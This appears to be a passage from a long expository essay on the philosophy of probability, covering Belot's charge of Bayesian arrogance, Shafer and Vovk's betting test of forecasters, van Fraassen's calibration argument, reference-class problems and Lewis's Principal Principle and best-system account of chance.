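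The philosopher Gordon Belot made this into a charge of arrogance in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013); "orgulity" is an old word for pride. He divides a forecaster's days into those when she gives snow a probability of at least 0.5 and those when she gives it a lower one, and asks whether her average forecast matches the frequency of snow in each group. By Dawid's theorem, she believes to degree 1 that the two will match in the long run. Yet Belot shows that the weather sequences for which they don't match are in one sense typical.

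Imagine two players who build an endless record of snowy and dry days by taking turns, each adding a finite stretch of any length. A set of records is typical in his sense if the second player can make the resulting record belong to it, whatever the first player does. Here the second player adds a snowy day whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and a dry day otherwise, and continues until the gap between forecast and frequency in one of the groups exceeds 0.25. Because this happens on every turn, the gap exceeds 0.25 again and again, however long the record gets.

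Belot has a similar result about convergence to the truth. If a Bayesian sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and has to judge whether it will eventually repeat itself forever, infinitely many sequences will mislead her, whatever her prior. She can change her prior to handle some of them, but others will then mislead her. Yet she must give probability 0 to the sequence being one that misleads her. Belot thinks a sensible person could choose a prior as the best available for the problem and still admit that the sequence might be one that misleads her, and he objects that Bayesians have to call this combination incoherent.

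Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) that Belot's notion of "typical" is a bad guide to what to believe. In the same game, the second player can add heads until the frequency of heads is above 0.99 and, on the next turn, add tails until it is below 0.01. In a typical sequence, the frequency therefore swings forever between values near 0 and near 1. Someone who let typicality guide their beliefs would need, before seeing any data, extreme opinions about how frequencies behave. The reply succeeds against Belot's use of "typical", but it doesn't answer the simpler complaint that a forecaster might want to give a probability of, say, 0.001 to being wrong in the long run, which the theorem forbids.

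### Beliefs that leave room for failure

The theorems about convergence to the truth assume countable additivity, an axiom about infinite lists of events that de Finetti rejected. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, points out that Belot's argument does not work against Bayesians who also reject the axiom, because they can coherently doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth.

For example, someone might be certain that the frequency with which a coin lands heads will change once. They believe to degree 1/2 that it will go from 10% to 90%, and to degree 1/2 that it will go from 90% to 10%. They have no idea when the change will happen, so they give each toss a probability of 0 of being the turning point. This is coherent if only finitely many bets are allowed. After any number of tosses, they are sure that the change has not happened yet.

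Suppose that the coin goes from 10% to 90% after 1,000 tosses. By toss 3,000 it will have landed heads about 1,900 times. Since the person is sure that the coin has not changed yet, they take this record as overwhelming evidence that it started at 90% and will later drop to 10%. They become practically certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be 0.1, but it will be 0.9. They could have predicted this mistake at the start, because their initial beliefs gave probability 1 to being misled.

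Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, call beliefs deceptive when they converge to certainty of a falsehood. They deny that a person with such beliefs is modest, even if the person admitted earlier that they might well be misled. Once the evidence has driven the probability of a hypothesis to 1 or 0, the person will bet and act on that probability. The earlier admission has no effect on any decision, because a misleading certainty feels exactly like a correct one.

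They apply this to a proposal by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, who mix an ordinary exchangeable set of beliefs with a peculiar one that gives probability 1 to every typical set. If the peculiar part has a weight of 0.1, the person starts out modest, believing to degree 0.1 that the frequency of heads will swing for ever between 0 and 1. But along every sequence except one, some finite stretch of tosses reduces that belief to 0, and it stays there even if the frequency does swing for ever.

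The result does not show that every modest set of beliefs is deceptive. Gong and colleagues mention a variant of one of Elga's examples in which the probability of the hypothesis stays at 1/2 whatever happens, so the person is never misled but never learns anything. Countably additive beliefs do not rule out deception either. Someone with exchangeable beliefs is certain from the start that the frequency will settle, and would remain certain even if it swung back and forth for ever. The difference is that they give this outcome a probability of 0.

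It seems that a person cannot use their own beliefs to check those beliefs. If the beliefs are countably additive, the person must be certain that they will pass the check, and if they are not, the person's doubts may vanish just when they are needed.

### Testing a forecaster by betting

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk check the forecasts from outside. Their theory is a game with three players, set out in Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*. Forecaster announces probabilities, Sceptic bets against them, and Reality, which is only a name for whatever settles the outcomes, determines what happens. Sceptic starts with 1.00 of play money. Each round goes as follows:

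1. Forecaster announces a number *a* between 0 and 1. This is her price for a ticket that pays 1.00 if the event happens and nothing if it does not.
2. Sceptic decides how many tickets to buy at that price. He can buy a fraction of a ticket, or sell tickets by buying a negative number.
3. Reality announces the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.
4. For each ticket he bought, Sceptic gains *y* − *a*, which is Forecaster's miss.

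Sceptic may never go into debt. A gambler with unlimited credit can keep doubling his bet until he wins, so his winning would not show that the forecasts were bad.

Suppose there are N rounds. Let S be the sum of Forecaster's misses so far. Sceptic's strategy is to buy 2S/N tickets in each round, so he buys if events have been happening more often than she forecast and sells if they have been happening less often. If the next miss is d, he gains 2Sd/N. Since (S + d)² = S² + 2Sd + d², this gain equals the increase in S² minus d², all divided by N. Adding up the rounds gives his capital:

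capital = 1 + (S² − sum of the squared misses)/N.

No squared miss is more than 1, so the squared misses in N rounds add up to at most N, and Sceptic's capital can never fall below 0. His final capital is at least S²/N, which is N times the square of the average miss. Over 10,000 rounds, either the frequency of the events differs from the average forecast by less than 0.1, or Sceptic multiplies his money by at least 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

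If Forecaster says 0.5 every time, his final capital depends only on how often the event happened:

| Times the event happened in 10,000 rounds | Sceptic's final capital |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.75 |
| 5,100 | 1.75 |
| 5,500 | 25.75 |
| 6,000 | 100.75 |

The result also extends to an endless game. Sceptic stakes a fixed fraction *c* of his capital in every round, so each round multiplies it by 1 + *c* × miss. If *c* is at most 1/2, the logarithm of his capital after n rounds is at least *c*S − *c*²n. So if his capital never exceeds some bound, the average miss S/n eventually stays below any number greater than *c*. Sceptic divides his initial 1.00 among strategies with *c* equal to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and matching strategies that bet in the other direction. Either his total capital exceeds every bound or the average miss approaches 0.

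Unlike Bernoulli's theorem, which assumed independent trials with the same probability p, the game assumes nothing about how Reality chooses. The events can be of different kinds, Forecaster can use any information and any method, and Reality can even choose after seeing the forecast, as Oakes's weather does, and the bets. In return, the conclusion is only that either the frequencies match the forecasts or Sceptic can make a fortune. Oakes's weather and the alternating snow are therefore possible, but Sceptic can make a fortune from a forecaster who meets them. Kadane's stubborn person fares worst, since on odd days they sell tickets on dry weather at a price of zero.

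### The frequencies of tested forecasts

Vovk uses this game to define what a probability means. Asserting a series of probabilities means claiming that nobody who bets at those prices will multiply their money by a large factor. He uses Harold Jeffreys's scale, on which a factor below about 3 is hardly worth mentioning, 10 is strong evidence against Forecaster and more than 100 is decisive.

On this reading, frequentist probability is a corollary. Take the inheritance of red-green colour blindness, one of Vovk's examples. If the mother is a carrier and the father has normal sight, then according to genetic theory a son will be colour-blind with probability 1/2. If we record only sons of such parents, every forecast is 1/2, so either the share of colour-blind sons approaches 1/2 or Sceptic can discredit the theory. The 1/2 already has a meaning at each birth, as a betting price, so its definition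 doesn't depend on the frequency. Von Mises, by contrast, could define a probability only in terms of an endless series.

Vovk also distinguishes between people and theories as forecasters. A person's probabilities are subjective, and their forecasts may suddenly get worse for many reasons. Genetic theory is a set of written instructions that anyone can follow. When such a theory is clearly stated and has survived serious attempts to win money by betting against it, Vovk thinks its probabilities take on features of objective ones. They match frequencies because people would otherwise have given up the theory.

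Forecasts can match the overall frequency and still fail the test. If Forecaster always says 0.5 and the outcomes alternate perfectly, the strategy in the table ends with 0.75, which gives no evidence against the forecasts. But a Sceptic who bets everything each round that the outcome will change doubles his money every time and has 1,024 after ten rounds. *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments* (2026), which applies the game to tests of quantum physics, notes that Sceptic's capital can grow without limit even while the frequencies converge. Probabilities therefore imply more than frequencies do, which agrees with von Mises's decision to add an axiom of randomness to the axiom that a limit exists.

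### Two forecasters who disagree

If two forecasters could give very different probabilities and both pass every test, neither set of probabilities would seem to be a feature of the world. Dawid proved in 1984 that two forecasters who predict one step ahead cannot keep passing every test forever while their probabilities remain very different. He called this result Jeffreys's law, though he admitted that the name was based on a distorted reading of a remark by Jeffreys.

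Suppose that one forecaster always says 0.5 and the other always says 0.6. Sceptic bets against both, using separate accounts that start at 1.00 each. In Vovk's proof he bets as if the truth lay between them:

1. For each outcome, multiply the two forecasters' probabilities and take the square root. For the event this gives √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5477, and for its absence √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4472.
2. Add the results. The sum is H = 0.99494. It would be exactly 1 if the forecasters agreed, and it is smaller the more they differ.
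3. Divide each square root by H, so that they add up to 1. This gives about 0.5505 and 0.4495, which Sceptic treats as his own probabilities.
4. Bet so that each account is multiplied by Sceptic's probability for what happened, divided by that forecaster's probability for it.

If the event happens, the account against the first forecaster is multiplied by 0.5505/0.5 = 1.101 and the account against the second by 0.5505/0.6 = 0.918. If it doesn't happen, the factors are 0.899 and 1.124. The outcome determines which account grows in a given round, but the product of the two accounts grows either way, by a factor of about 1.0102, which is 1/H². After 1,000 rounds, the geometric mean of the two capitals (the square root of their product) is (1/0.99494)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 160.

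| Times the event happened in 1,000 rounds | Capital against "0.5" | Capital against "0.6" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.006 | 4.3 million |
| 550 | 150 | 172 |
| 600 | 3.8 million | 0.007 |

At least one account always reaches 160, so at least one forecaster is discredited. Both are discredited if the frequency falls midway between their forecasts. Forecasters whose forecasts are closer together can coexist for longer. For forecasts of 0.50 and 0.51, the geometric mean of the two accounts takes about 92,000 rounds to reach 100.

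The law also applies to Schwarz's two scientists, whose estimates of the half-life are coherent but very different, at 42 seconds and 42 years. If neither changes their estimate, the first gives an atom a probability of 1/2 of decaying in the next 42 seconds, and the second gives it about 0.00000002. The geometric mean of Sceptic's accounts then passes 100 after fourteen atoms. The test supplies the standard beyond coherence that Schwarz was looking for, without determining which priors are irrational.

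David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people's forecasts of the whole future will converge as evidence accumulates, provided their initial beliefs agree in a certain sense about what is possible. Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, removes that condition and shows that either the two forecasts converge or Sceptic can get rich against at least one forecaster. The result gives no estimate of how long this takes. It also fails if nobody ever learns an outcome for certain, because two forecasters who never change their opinions can then disagree for ever without either losing anything.

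### What the game takes for granted

The game needs repeated forecasts, but they can be about different kinds of events, such as elections, trains and the weather. One event can discredit a forecast only if the forecast was very confident, because Sceptic can at most multiply his money by 1/*a* with a ticket priced at *a*. If someone gives a candidate a probability of 0.7 and the candidate loses, a Sceptic who bet everything on the loss has 3.33 times what he started with, only just above the level that Jeffreys thought worth mentioning.

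It also needs a rule for rejecting a forecaster whose opponent has become rich, which the mathematics doesn't supply. If the outcomes really came from Forecaster's probabilities, Sceptic could still multiply his money by 100 through luck, but the probability that he would ever do so, however long he played, is at most 0.01. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) gives the general bound, which is 1 divided by the factor by which the money grows. Rejecting Forecaster when that factor reaches 100 therefore applies Cournot's principle in the language of betting. *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* (2026) still calls this the central principle in applying probability. Someone who doesn't accept it can maintain that Forecaster's probabilities were right and Sceptic was lucky.

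The bets must be fixed before the results are known. In *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), Shafer recommends teaching statistical tests as bets, partly because people already distrust a bet described only after the result is known and understand that a successful gambler may have been lucky. He doubts that new terminology will stop researchers from searching through data for a striking result, because he traces the habit back to Laplace and Poisson. A researcher who tests by betting can change direction halfway through a study without having planned to, as long as each new bet comes before its result and risks only the money left from the previous ones.

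The same method can test the claim that a series consists of independent trials with some unknown probability θ. Sceptic plays a separate game against each possible value of θ, using the same data, and *E-values as statistical evidence* counts only the smallest of his capitals. Suppose he bets in advance that 20 tosses will alternate perfectly, starting with heads, and they do. Against a given θ, his money is multiplied by 1/[θ¹⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰], which is smallest at θ = 1/2, where it is 2²⁰, or about a million. He has therefore discredited every value of θ. This also discredits exchangeable beliefs, which are mixtures of those values, though conditioning on the data could never have done so.

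*Axioms for validity* (2026) describes Shafer's game as one against a bookmaker with beliefs P, who accepts a bet if it seems at least as good to them as declining it. To get Shafer's version, we need one last assumption, which is that the bookmaker is risk-neutral and so cares only about the average gain. A cautious person who believes in heads to degree 1/2 might ask for 0.55 rather than 0.50 to sell a ticket on heads. Small stakes or play money make this less of a problem, but strictly speaking the game tests the prices a person announces, and these reveal degrees of belief only if the person is willing both to buy and to sell at them.

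## Can degrees of belief be derived from frequencies, or is objective chance needed too?

Yudkowsky remarked that frequentist probabilities follow from subjective ones, but that subjective probabilities cannot be derived from frequentist ones. Several philosophers have tried to derive them. They need to explain why beliefs should obey the rules of probability, without relying on bets as the Dutch book argument does. They also need to explain why a person should hold a particular degree of belief, such as 0.6 that a chip drawn from a bag will be red when six of the ten chips in the bag are red.

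### Ramsey's toadstools

Ramsey took a first step toward linking degrees of belief to frequencies in *Truth and Probability*. He thought we can judge a single opinion only as true or false, but we can judge a habit of forming opinions by how often it leads to the truth. Suppose that whenever someone sees a yellow toadstool, they believe to some degree that it is unwholesome. Ramsey held that the best degree of belief for this habit to produce is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

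Say the proportion is 7 in 10. If the habit produces a degree of belief x, its average squared error over many yellow toadstools is 0.7 × (1 − x)² + 0.3 × x², which simplifies to 0.21 + (x − 0.7)². This is smallest when x is 0.7. (Ramsey did not use this score. He said that the result follows from the meaning of "degree of belief".)

Someone who has counted the toadstools can use the argument to judge how good another person's habit is, but it doesn't help a walker who has never counted any. It also does not guarantee that a person's beliefs obey the rules of probability, because beliefs about one thing can come from several habits. In *Calibration* (1983), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagines being asked in Toronto how likely precipitation is today. He looks in an almanac, finds that about one day in five has some, and says 1/5. Asked about snow, he looks out of the window at a cold,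 overcast December day and says 1/3. Each figure may be the correct frequency for the days he had in mind. But snow is a kind of precipitation, so it cannot be more probable than precipitation.

### Van Fraassen's calibration argument

Keynes had put three questions to anyone who bases opinions on frequencies. How does a person choose the class of cases to count? Where do the estimated frequencies come from? And why should the resulting opinions obey the rules of probability? Van Fraassen thinks the last question matters most, and he answers it with an argument modelled on the Dutch book. It has three premises:

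1. A person who says that rain seems 60% likely is expressing an attitude, much as someone who makes a promise is doing more than describing themselves. We can ask at the time whether an attitude is reasonable, and later whether events have vindicated it.
2. An attitude is unreasonable if nothing that could happen would vindicate it.
3. For a frequentist, calibration is what vindicates a set of probabilities.

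Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains the third premise as the idea that calibration is a "good-making feature" of a person's beliefs. Frequentists can accept this idea more readily than talk of bets. Dawid noted that calibration resembles the frequency definition of probability but does not require repeated trials under constant conditions.

Van Fraassen has to define calibration carefully, because a crude definition lets incoherent beliefs pass. Suppose that on each of 100 days someone gives "rain" a probability of 0.3, "rain or snow" 0.5, and "rain, snow or hail" 0.3. It never rains, but it snows on 50 days and hails on another 10. Half of the statements given 0.5 are true, as are 60 of the 200 given 0.3. By the crude definition, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, even though the person thought "rain, snow or hail" less likely than "rain or snow".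 Van Fraassen avoids this by counting each kind of statement separately.

A single statement raises another difficulty, because its frequency of truth can only be 0 or 1. Van Fraassen asks instead whether a person's probabilities could come as close to calibration as we like if we added more cases. The person must give the added cases exactly the same probabilities as the original.

People with incoherent beliefs fail this test. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.6 that it will not. Imagine any number of days that seem to this person just like tomorrow. If it rains on a fraction f of them, it stays dry on 1 − f, so the two forecasts miss by |0.6 − f| and |0.4 − f|. These errors add up to at least 0.2, so at least one is 0.1 or more, however many days we add. Someone whose degrees of belief are 0.6 and 0.4 passes, because it could rain on six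 days in ten. Van Fraassen proves the general result that, for finitely many events, beliefs can approach calibration if and only if they obey the rules of probability.

The proof works, but its premises are open to doubt. Someone who will face only one tomorrow may not care whether a series of imaginary days would match their forecast. The result also doesn't require beliefs to match real frequencies. Someone who knows that six of the ten chips are red, but believes only to degree 0.2 that a chip will be red, is coherent and so passes the test. Van Fraassen therefore derives the *rules* for belief from the way frequencies behave, but not any particular degree of belief from a frequency.

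#### Calibrated but uninformative

Calibration is also an odd goal. Suppose that 20 of 100 days begin overcast and 80 begin clear. It rains on 16 of the overcast days and four of the clear ones, 20 days in all. The table compares three forecasters by their Brier score, which is their average squared error, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Forecast on overcast days | Forecast on clear days | Calibrated? | Brier score |
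|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the overall rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.160 |
| Looks at the sky | 0.8 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.070 |
| Looks at the sky and exaggerates | 0.9 | 0 | No | 0.074 |

The first forecaster is no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella, while the third is much more helpful despite being miscalibrated on every day of the year. Van Fraassen accepts that using the same class of cases for every question would leave someone's judgments without content. He compares calibration with truth in science, where a bold theory tells us more but is more likely to be false. This doesn't defeat his argument, because he uses calibration only as a minimum requirement. But if calibration is only part of what makes a forecast good, it is less obvious that giving up any chance of it makes a person unreasonable.

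### Shimony's estimates

The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony published a similar argument in 1988. According to *Calibration* (Weirich 2009), Shimony held that degrees of belief have the epistemic goal of matching our estimates of objective probabilities. These estimates obey the rules of probability, so degrees of belief must obey them too to reach that goal.

The weak point is the claim that estimates obey the rules of probability. Suppose there are three drums of tickets, one half red and half blue, one half red and half green, and one half blue and half green. Somebody will draw from one of the drums, and nobody knows which. Half the tickets are red in two of the three drums, so the likeliest value for the proportion of red is 1/2. The same goes for blue and for green, but these three estimates add up to 3/2. Averaging over the drums gives 1/3 for each colour, and these estimates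 add up to 1, but we have to weight each drum by how strongly we believe it is the one being used. If those weights already have to obey the rules of probability, the argument is circular.

Shimony could answer that three estimates of 1/2 cannot all be right, but 1/3 for each colour cannot be right either, since no drum has those proportions. The thirds are better because they are closer to the truth whichever drum it is. Their total squared error is always 1/6, compared with 1/4 for the three halves. This is a good reason to prefer them, but it is the reasoning of Joyce's accuracy argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* covers both kinds of argument and describes the underlying idea as showing that some other state of belief would do better however the world turned out. Weirich thinks that a few revisions can save Shimony's version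 and make it a good alternative to the Dutch book.

Shimony's argument starts from objective probabilities, so even if it succeeds, it derives rules for belief from frequencies only for someone who already thinks that objective probabilities are frequencies.

### Believing to degree x because the frequency is x

To derive the values of degrees of belief as well as the rules they follow, we need a principle that connects them directly to frequencies. Under the usual principle, someone who knows that a fraction x of some class has a property, and knows nothing else relevant about one member, should believe to degree x that this member has it. People rely on this principle all the time, as when a surgeon tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation.

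Coherence alone lets us derive only the average of a person's degrees of belief from a known frequency. The expected frequency in a series is the average of the single-case probabilities, so someone who is certain that 900 of 1,000 patients will survive must have degrees of belief about the individual patients that average 0.9. But they could believe to degree 0.99 that each of 500 patients will survive and to degree 0.81 that each of the others will. Their degree of belief is 0.9 for every patient only if they treat all the patients alike, as someone whose beliefs are exchangeable in de Finetti's sense does.

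A known frequency fixes a degree of belief only together with a judgment about which cases to treat alike. A frequentist may say that a person who knows nothing to distinguish the patients has no right to assign them different probabilities. That sounds right, but it is a rule about what to believe when one lacks information, and counting cases cannot establish it.

### Two survival rates for one woman

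That judgment becomes hard when a person belongs to several classes. Ruth is sixty, smokes, and runs regularly. Suppose that 90% of women her age live for another ten years, as do 80% of those who smoke and 95% of those who run regularly. Under the rule, she should believe to degree 0.8 that she will live to seventy, and also to degree 0.95.

Records for women who both smoke and run would help, but there may not be any. The separate rates for smokers and runners don't determine the rate for women who do both. Suppose the figures come from 1,000 smokers and 1,000 runners, and that 20 women were in both groups but nobody recorded which ones.

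| Group | Survivors if all 20 died | Survivors if all 20 lived |
|---|---|---|
| 980 smokers who do not run | 800 | 780 |
| 980 runners who do not smoke | 950 | 930 |
| 20 women who do both | 0 | 20 |

In both columns 800 smokers and 950 runners survive, so the published rates are compatible with any survival rate from 0 to 100% among women like Ruth. Better records would only postpone the problem, because Ruth also has a particular job, diet and family history, and the class of women who share all her characteristics has one member. The survival rate in that class is either 0 or 100%, and nobody will know which for ten years.

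Frequentists have responded in several ways. Von Mises would have said of Ruth, as he did of Mr. X, that no probability can be assigned to her survival. Venn, as van Fraassen reads him, let people choose the class, and choose differently on different occasions. Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, but neither of Ruth's classes, smokers and runners, is narrower than the other. Henry Kyburg worked out formal rules for choosing the class from whatever statistics a person has. Van Fraassen considers this the most successful attempt of its kind but doubts that it has succeeded yet. He adds that we would still have to ask why following such rules is rational. His own view is that people may choose within limits set by reason.

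On the Bayesian view, Ruth should condition on everything she knows about herself, including that she smokes and that she runs, rather than look for the right class. She might assume that smoking and running are independent among the women who will live to seventy and also among those who will not. The odds of survival are 9 to 1 for women in general, 4 to 1 for smokers and 19 to 1 for runners. Smoking therefore multiplies the odds by 4/9 and running by 19/9, which brings them to about 8.4 to 1, a probability of 0.894. But the assumption of independence doesn't come from the records. Someone who suspected that running is dangerous for smokers would get a lower figure, and a subjective Bayesian has no grounds for calling either of them wrong.

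Objective Bayesians want more agreement than this. In a 2010 book, the philosopher Jon Williamson proposed that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, fit the evidence about physical probabilities, and otherwise be as non-committal as possible. If the evidence shows only that Ruth's probability lies somewhere from 0.8 to 0.95, the least committal value is the one nearest 1/2, which is 0.8. Anyone with the same evidence would get the same answer. But 0.8 is the smokers' rate, so the fact that Ruth runs has made no difference.

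What counts as non-committal also depends on how one lists the possibilities. With rates of 0.2 and 0.6 instead, Ruth's degree of belief would be 1/2 if the possibilities were living and dying, but 1/3 if they were living, dying of heart disease and dying of something else.

### Lewis's Principal Principle

Some philosophers conclude that there must also be objective chance, a kind of probability that belongs to the single case and that beliefs about that case ought to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three main concepts of probability: support by evidence, a person's confidence, and a physical quantity that does not depend on what anyone thinks. Carnap accepted two concepts, evidential support and long-run frequency. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), also accepted two, but his were degree of belief and objective chance.

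Lewis begins with questions about a coin that somebody will toss at noon:

- You are sure that the chance of heads is 50%. How strongly should you believe that the coin will land heads? Lewis answers 50%.
- You are still sure of this, but you learn that the coin is lopsided, that it has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and that similar coins land heads about 90% of the time. His answer is still 50%.
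- It is now afternoon, and a fairly reliable witness says that the coin landed heads. You are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%. Now the answer is close to 100%.

The second answer looks strange because few people would remain sure that the chance is 50% after seeing such a record. Lewis agrees that remaining sure might be unreasonable. But he thinks past tosses should affect what you expect only by changing what you believe about the chance, so if you are still sure it is 50%, they should have no effect.

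He sums up the answers in what he calls the Principal Principle. Let C be any reasonable set of degrees of belief for someone who does not yet have any evidence. Let X be the statement that the chance of A at time t is x, and let E be any other evidence that is compatible with X and "admissible" at t. Then

C(A | X and E) = x.

If you are unsure of the chance, you take an average. Lewis imagines someone who believes to degree 0.27 that the chance of heads is 0.5, to degree 0.22 that it is 0.35, and to degree 0.51 that it is 0.8. They should believe in heads to degree

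0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.62.

If the coin lands heads, then by Bayes' theorem the person's degree of belief that the chance is 0.8 rises from 0.51 to 0.408/0.62, or about 0.66. If they think the chance is the same on every toss and does not depend on earlier results, their degree of belief in heads on the next toss should be 0.68.

#### Admissible evidence

The principle must be restricted to admissible evidence, because otherwise it would contradict the rules of probability. As Schwarz explains in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*, if E includes the information that A is false, those rules make C(A | X and E) equal to 0, whatever x is. Lewis calls evidence admissible if it affects our beliefs about an outcome only through our beliefs about its chance. He has no exact definition, but he considers information about the history of the world up to time t, and about how chances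 depend on history, to be generally admissible.

A statement about chance can easily reveal information about the future. Suppose you enter a labyrinth at 11:00 and toss a coin at every fork. Your chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42% when you enter, falls to 26% by 11:30 after some bad luck, rises to 78% by 11:45, and is 100% once you arrive at 11:49. If someone told you at 11:00 that your chance would be 26% at 11:30, the statement would reveal your bad luck in the first half hour, so it is inadmissible at 11:00.

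Jon Williamson and three colleagues argued that anyone who accepts Lewis's principle must also accept the principle of indifference, the rule that people with no reason to favour one possibility over others should believe them all equally. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) rejects this claim. If the paper is right, a Bayesian can let known chances guide beliefs without accepting the rest of Williamson's programme.

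#### Why chance and not just frequency

Lewis gives several reasons to think that something other than frequency must constrain degrees of belief. One is that we think a radioactive atom has a certain chance of decaying this year whether or not any similar atoms exist. His others, which resemble Hájek's objections to frequentism, are that a fair coin can produce any frequency of heads and that no one series *would* result if it were tossed forever.

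Objective chance would also give Ruth a single number. Her chance today of living to seventy depends on the whole history of the world up to now, including her smoking and her running, so she doesn't need to choose a reference class to define it. But she can't observe this chance directly. Her best evidence for it is how long other women have lived, so she still has to decide which women's records to use.

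Lewis's principle implies that the chance of A at a time equals the degree to which any reasonable person would believe A if they knew all of history so far and how chances depend on it. Reasonable degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, so chances must too. If many coin tosses have the same chance of heads whatever happened earlier, Bernoulli's calculation then shows that the frequency of heads has a high chance of being close to that value. Lewis concludes, "That much of frequentism is true." The rules for chance therefore come from the rules for belief, but those rules don't determine the value of any particular chance. Lewis wondered whether anyone but a subjectivist could understand objective chance at all.

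### What could a chance be?

One answer, associated with Popper, is that a chance is a *propensity*, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. Paul Humphreys raised a well-known difficulty. Two machines each make half of a factory's bolts, and 1% of the new machine's bolts are defective, as are 3% of the old machine's. By Bayes' theorem, a defective bolt came from the new machine with probability 1/4. But a bolt has no tendency to have come from a particular machine, since it was made before anyone picked it up. Lewis's account handles this better. Lewis holds that "What's past is no longer chancy", so the chance that this bolt came from the new machine is now 0 or 1, and the 1/4 is a degree of belief.

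A propensity theory must also explain the Principal Principle. *From Chance to Credence* reports Lewis's demand that anyone who identifies chance with a feature of the world, such as primitive propensities, show why knowing about that feature should constrain what we expect. Saying that a coin has a tendency of strength 0.5 to land heads gives the feature a suggestive name, but it does not show why our degree of belief in heads should also be 0.5.

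#### The best system

Lewis hoped to avoid facts about chance that go beyond the particular things that happen. He later defended the view that chances are the probabilities given by the best theory of the world's whole history. The best theory is the one that best balances simplicity, informativeness, and fit with what happens. A theory fits well if it gives a high probability to the actual course of events.

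Suppose that all the coin tosses in history number a million, and that 500,317 are heads. A list of the results would be fully informative but very long. A theory that gives heads a chance of 0.500317 on each toss fits the record as well as any constant chance can. A theory that says 0.5 is simpler, and the probability it gives to the record is lower by a factor of only about 1.2. The gain in simplicity outweighs this small loss of fit, so the chance of heads is 0.5. The chance depends on the pattern of actual tosses but need not equal the frequency of heads. A coin that somebody tosses once and then melts also has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, because the theory covers coins in general.

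In 1980 Lewis had considered this idea and rejected it because it conflicts with his own Principal Principle, a problem he called the "big bad bug". Suppose, for simplicity, that the best theory always sets the chance of heads equal to the overall frequency, and that a world contains only ten tosses, five of which land heads. The chance of heads is then 1/2, so the chance that all ten land heads is 1/1024. But if all ten did, the best theory would set the chance of heads at 1. So a person who is certain that the chance is 1/2 must be certain that the tosses will not all land heads, whereas the Principal Principle requires them to believe to degree 1/1024 that they will.

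In 1994 Lewis proposed a repair, in which a person's degree of belief in A should match the chance of A conditional on the theory of chance being true. In the ten-toss world, someone who knows that the chance of heads is 1/2 knows that there will be exactly five heads. If the first three tosses land heads, only two of the other seven can, so they should believe to degree 2/7 that the fourth will, rather than the 1/2 that the original principle required. In a world with 10,000 tosses the corresponding figure is 0.49985, so the repair makes almost no difference to ordinary cases. Finn (2014), in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, argues that the repair fails because Lewis misdiagnosed where the conflict lies.

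The repaired belief is the same as for drawing without replacement from an urn of ten balls, five of them marked "heads". This suggests how a defender could explain why best-system chances should guide belief. These chances summarise all of history, so someone who knows them knows roughly how often things happen and can reason from that to the next case. But this reasoning uses the rule that someone who knows the frequency of heads is x should believe to degree x that the next toss will land heads, and the rule works only for someone who treats the tosses alike.

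### Denying that chance exists

De Finetti, who recognised no probability except degree of belief, would have replaced the three possible chances in Lewis's questions with three possible long-run frequencies. Someone with exchangeable beliefs who gave these frequencies the weights 0.27, 0.22 and 0.51 would also have a degree of belief of 0.62 in heads, and of 0.68 in a second head after the first. The two views lead to the same prices for every bet on the tosses, so no record of tosses could be evidence for one over the other.

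Lewis and de Finetti differ about what a person can get wrong. On Lewis's view, someone is unreasonable if they are sure the chance of heads is 50% and have no inadmissible evidence, but believe in heads to degree 0.9. On de Finetti's view, the person can be sure only of a frequency, and someone who expects half the tosses to land heads can coherently believe to degree 0.9 that this one will.

De Finetti's account is simple, but it leaves stable frequencies unexplained. People who treat coin tosses or radioactive atoms as exchangeable make excellent predictions, and on his account this is a fortunate fit between their opinions and the world. He could reply that no theory of probability has to explain why nature is regular.

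Lewis has to leave other things unexplained. He had no definition of admissible evidence or of a reasonable starting point for belief. In 1980 he saw two possible accounts of what fixes the chances. Either there are facts about the world beyond all the particular things that happen in it, or reason is so strict that everyone who knew the whole of history so far would have to hold the same degrees of belief. He found neither easy to believe and did not choose between them. The best-system account avoids the choice but loses the explanation of stable frequencies that chances seemed to offer, because a summary of how all the tosses landed cannot be the reason they landed that way. It leaves that stability as much a brute fact as de Finetti did.
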